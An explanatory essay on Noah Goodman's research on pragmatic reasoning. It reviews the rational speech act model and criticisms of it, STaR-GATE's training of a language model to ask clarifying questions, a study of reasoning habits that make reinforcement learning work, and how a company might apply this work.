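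Goodman and five colleagues replied in *Relevant and Robust* (2015) that their research on communication had used the same choice rule throughout. Marcus and Davis conceded this in *Still searching for principles*, but answered that probabilistic models of other abilities use other rules and that no principle determines which to use. They added that the model assumes, without justification, that the listener knows which words the speaker could have chosen. The concession clears Frank and Goodman of picking a rule to suit one experiment, but doesn't establish that people follow the rule.

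Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues later made a more damaging criticism of the experiment in *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games* (2021). They found that only about 17 per cent of the original items allowed a listener to single out an object by reasoning about the speaker. In most of the others, either the word fitted only one object or no reasoning could identify the object. A model of a literal listener, who used only the word's meaning and how much each object stood out, fitted the bets as well as the original model did. Their own three experiments produced only modest evidence that listeners think about what else the speaker could have said.

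However, an earlier replication that Sikos and colleagues describe used only the informative kind of item, and its figures favour the reasoning listener. The objects were a green circle, a green square and a blue circle. The green circle stood out least, with 12 per cent of the choices when the word was unknown, against 30 for the green square and 58 for the blue circle. Putting those figures into the formulas, with α at 1, gives these predictions for how often people should choose the green circle:

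| Word heard | Literal listener | Reasoning listener | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| "green" | 29% | 38% | 64% |
| "circle" | 17% | 24% | 35% |

The reasoning listener comes closer both times, and participants went further in the same direction than it predicts. This is one replication with one type of item, so it does not overturn the broader comparison, but it suggests that the basic model's numbers can be wrong even where people reason roughly as it describes. Sikos and colleagues also note that people who play a single round with a stranger have little reason to think hard about what the stranger means. People who work together for months have more reason to think about what the others mean.

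### Training a model to ask questions

The rational speech act model extracts as much as possible from what a person has already said, but often that isn't enough and the listener has to ask. *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken et al., 2024), which Goodman co-wrote, adapts STaR to train a language model to ask useful questions. It cites earlier evidence that training on human ratings can make models less likely to ask follow-up questions, which supports Zelikman's complaint about single-reply training.

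The method uses three models. The Questioner, which receives the training, sees a request such as one for a pasta recipe. The Roleplayer plays the person who made the request and has a written description of that person, which the Questioner can't see. The Oracle also has the description, and uses it to write an ideal answer. Each round of training then works as follows:

1. The Questioner and the Roleplayer hold ten conversations about each request, with up to three questions in each.
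2. The program measures how probable the ideal answer becomes, according to the original untrained Questioner, after each conversation.
3. It keeps the best of the ten and has the current Questioner write an answer to the request at the end.
4. It fine-tunes the original Questioner on the questions and the answer, but not on the Roleplayer's replies.

The quantity to maximise is

J = Σ E[log p(g | t, c)]

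where t is the request, c the conversation and g the ideal answer, and the sum covers all pairs of requests and people. Unlike STaR's all-or-nothing reward, this one is a matter of degree and depends on what a question makes possible later. Suppose the person is vegetarian. If the ideal recipe has a log probability of −80 after a question about diet and −95 after one about the size of the saucepan, the program keeps the conversation about diet.

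Andukuri and colleagues combined 550 everyday requests with 110 invented people to make 25,500 cases, some of which they held back for testing. The Questioner was a version of Mistral 7B, the Roleplayer was the larger Mixtral and the Oracle was GPT-4. After two rounds of training, the Questioner's answers beat the original model's on 72 per cent of tasks. The improvement held with Roleplayers the Questioner had not trained with.

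Step 3 was necessary. When the researchers trained the model on questions alone, it became worse at answering. When they trained it on the Oracle's answers instead of its own, it began to make things up, probably because those answers contained personal details that had never come up in the conversation.

Some of the measured gain had little to do with understanding the individual. The ideal answer also became more probable, though by a smaller amount, when the replies came from the wrong person, because many people's tastes overlap. Language models produced both the people and the ideal answers, and real users may be vaguer or less patient. The formula for J also has no equivalent of C(u), the cost of speaking, and the researchers set the length of each conversation in advance. The model therefore learned what to ask, but not whether a question was worth the user's time. *Socratic Students*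 (2025), which cites STaR-GATE, instead uses question-asking to teach models to learn.

### Why RL works better on some models than others

A second paper from Goodman's group, *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), is about what a model must be able to do before RL can improve it. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues gave the same training to two open-weight models (ones whose trained parameters anyone can download and train further) of similar size, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. The task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

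Both models began with similarly low scores. After 250 training steps, Qwen solved about 60 per cent of the puzzles and Llama about 30. The researchers looked for four habits in the models' written reasoning: checking a result, abandoning a failed approach, setting an intermediate goal, and working backwards from the target. Before training, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama.

Gandhi and colleagues tested whether the habits caused the difference by fine-tuning Llama on worked puzzles that displayed them, then repeating the RL. Llama now matched or exceeded Qwen. Examples with wrong answers helped just as much if the reasoning showed the right habits. Examples padded with meaningless text left Llama at 30 to 35 per cent, so longer answers alone did not explain the improvement. Further pretraining on web pages about mathematics, selected for the same habits, also brought Llama up to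 Qwen's level.

RL strengthens what a model already does in its successful attempts, so it can't reward abandoning a bad approach if the model never does so. This is relevant to the objection that larger models will pick up conversational skills anyway. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters showed the four habits more often than the small one, but still seldom abandoned a failed approach. The evidence comes from one number game and mostly from small models, so it is only suggestive about conversation.

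### Uses for Humans&

The company lists understanding users among its published aims but doesn't mention Goodman's research there, so the connections that follow are inferences rather than statements by the founders.

In the earlier example, Ben wants a product released in May. Suppose he writes "I'd prefer May" when he could have written "It has to be May". The first sentence is true whether his preference is mild or firm, but the second is true only if it is firm. If both are equally likely at the start and α is 1, the reasoning listener assigns a probability of 0.75 to a mild preference. A model that drew this conclusion might suggest June to Ben, or ask him what he needs in May.

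But Ben may be understating his need out of politeness, or someone else in his place may exaggerate to get a better deal. The basic formulas assume that the speaker wants to be understood, which isn't always true in a negotiation. Researchers have extended the model to speakers with other motives, such as politeness, but a real conversation has too many possible sentences and meanings to list. Humans& is therefore more likely to use the general idea, that people choose their words for a reason, than the formulas themselves.

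STaR-GATE is closer to something a company could build on. Its Roleplayer is a simple user simulator, so a model can practise on thousands of conversations without waiting for real people. The cognitive behaviours study suggests first giving the model examples of people asking questions and correcting misunderstandings, then using RL to strengthen those habits.

Neither method deals with a group. STaR-GATE rewards a question for helping one person, and a question that helps Ben may make agreement with Ana harder. Goodman has studied groups, but as a psychologist. His publications include two papers on how people communicate with one another, without a model taking part: "Two's company but six is a crowd" (2022) and a 2024 paper on how the structure of a group's interaction affects the conventions it develops.
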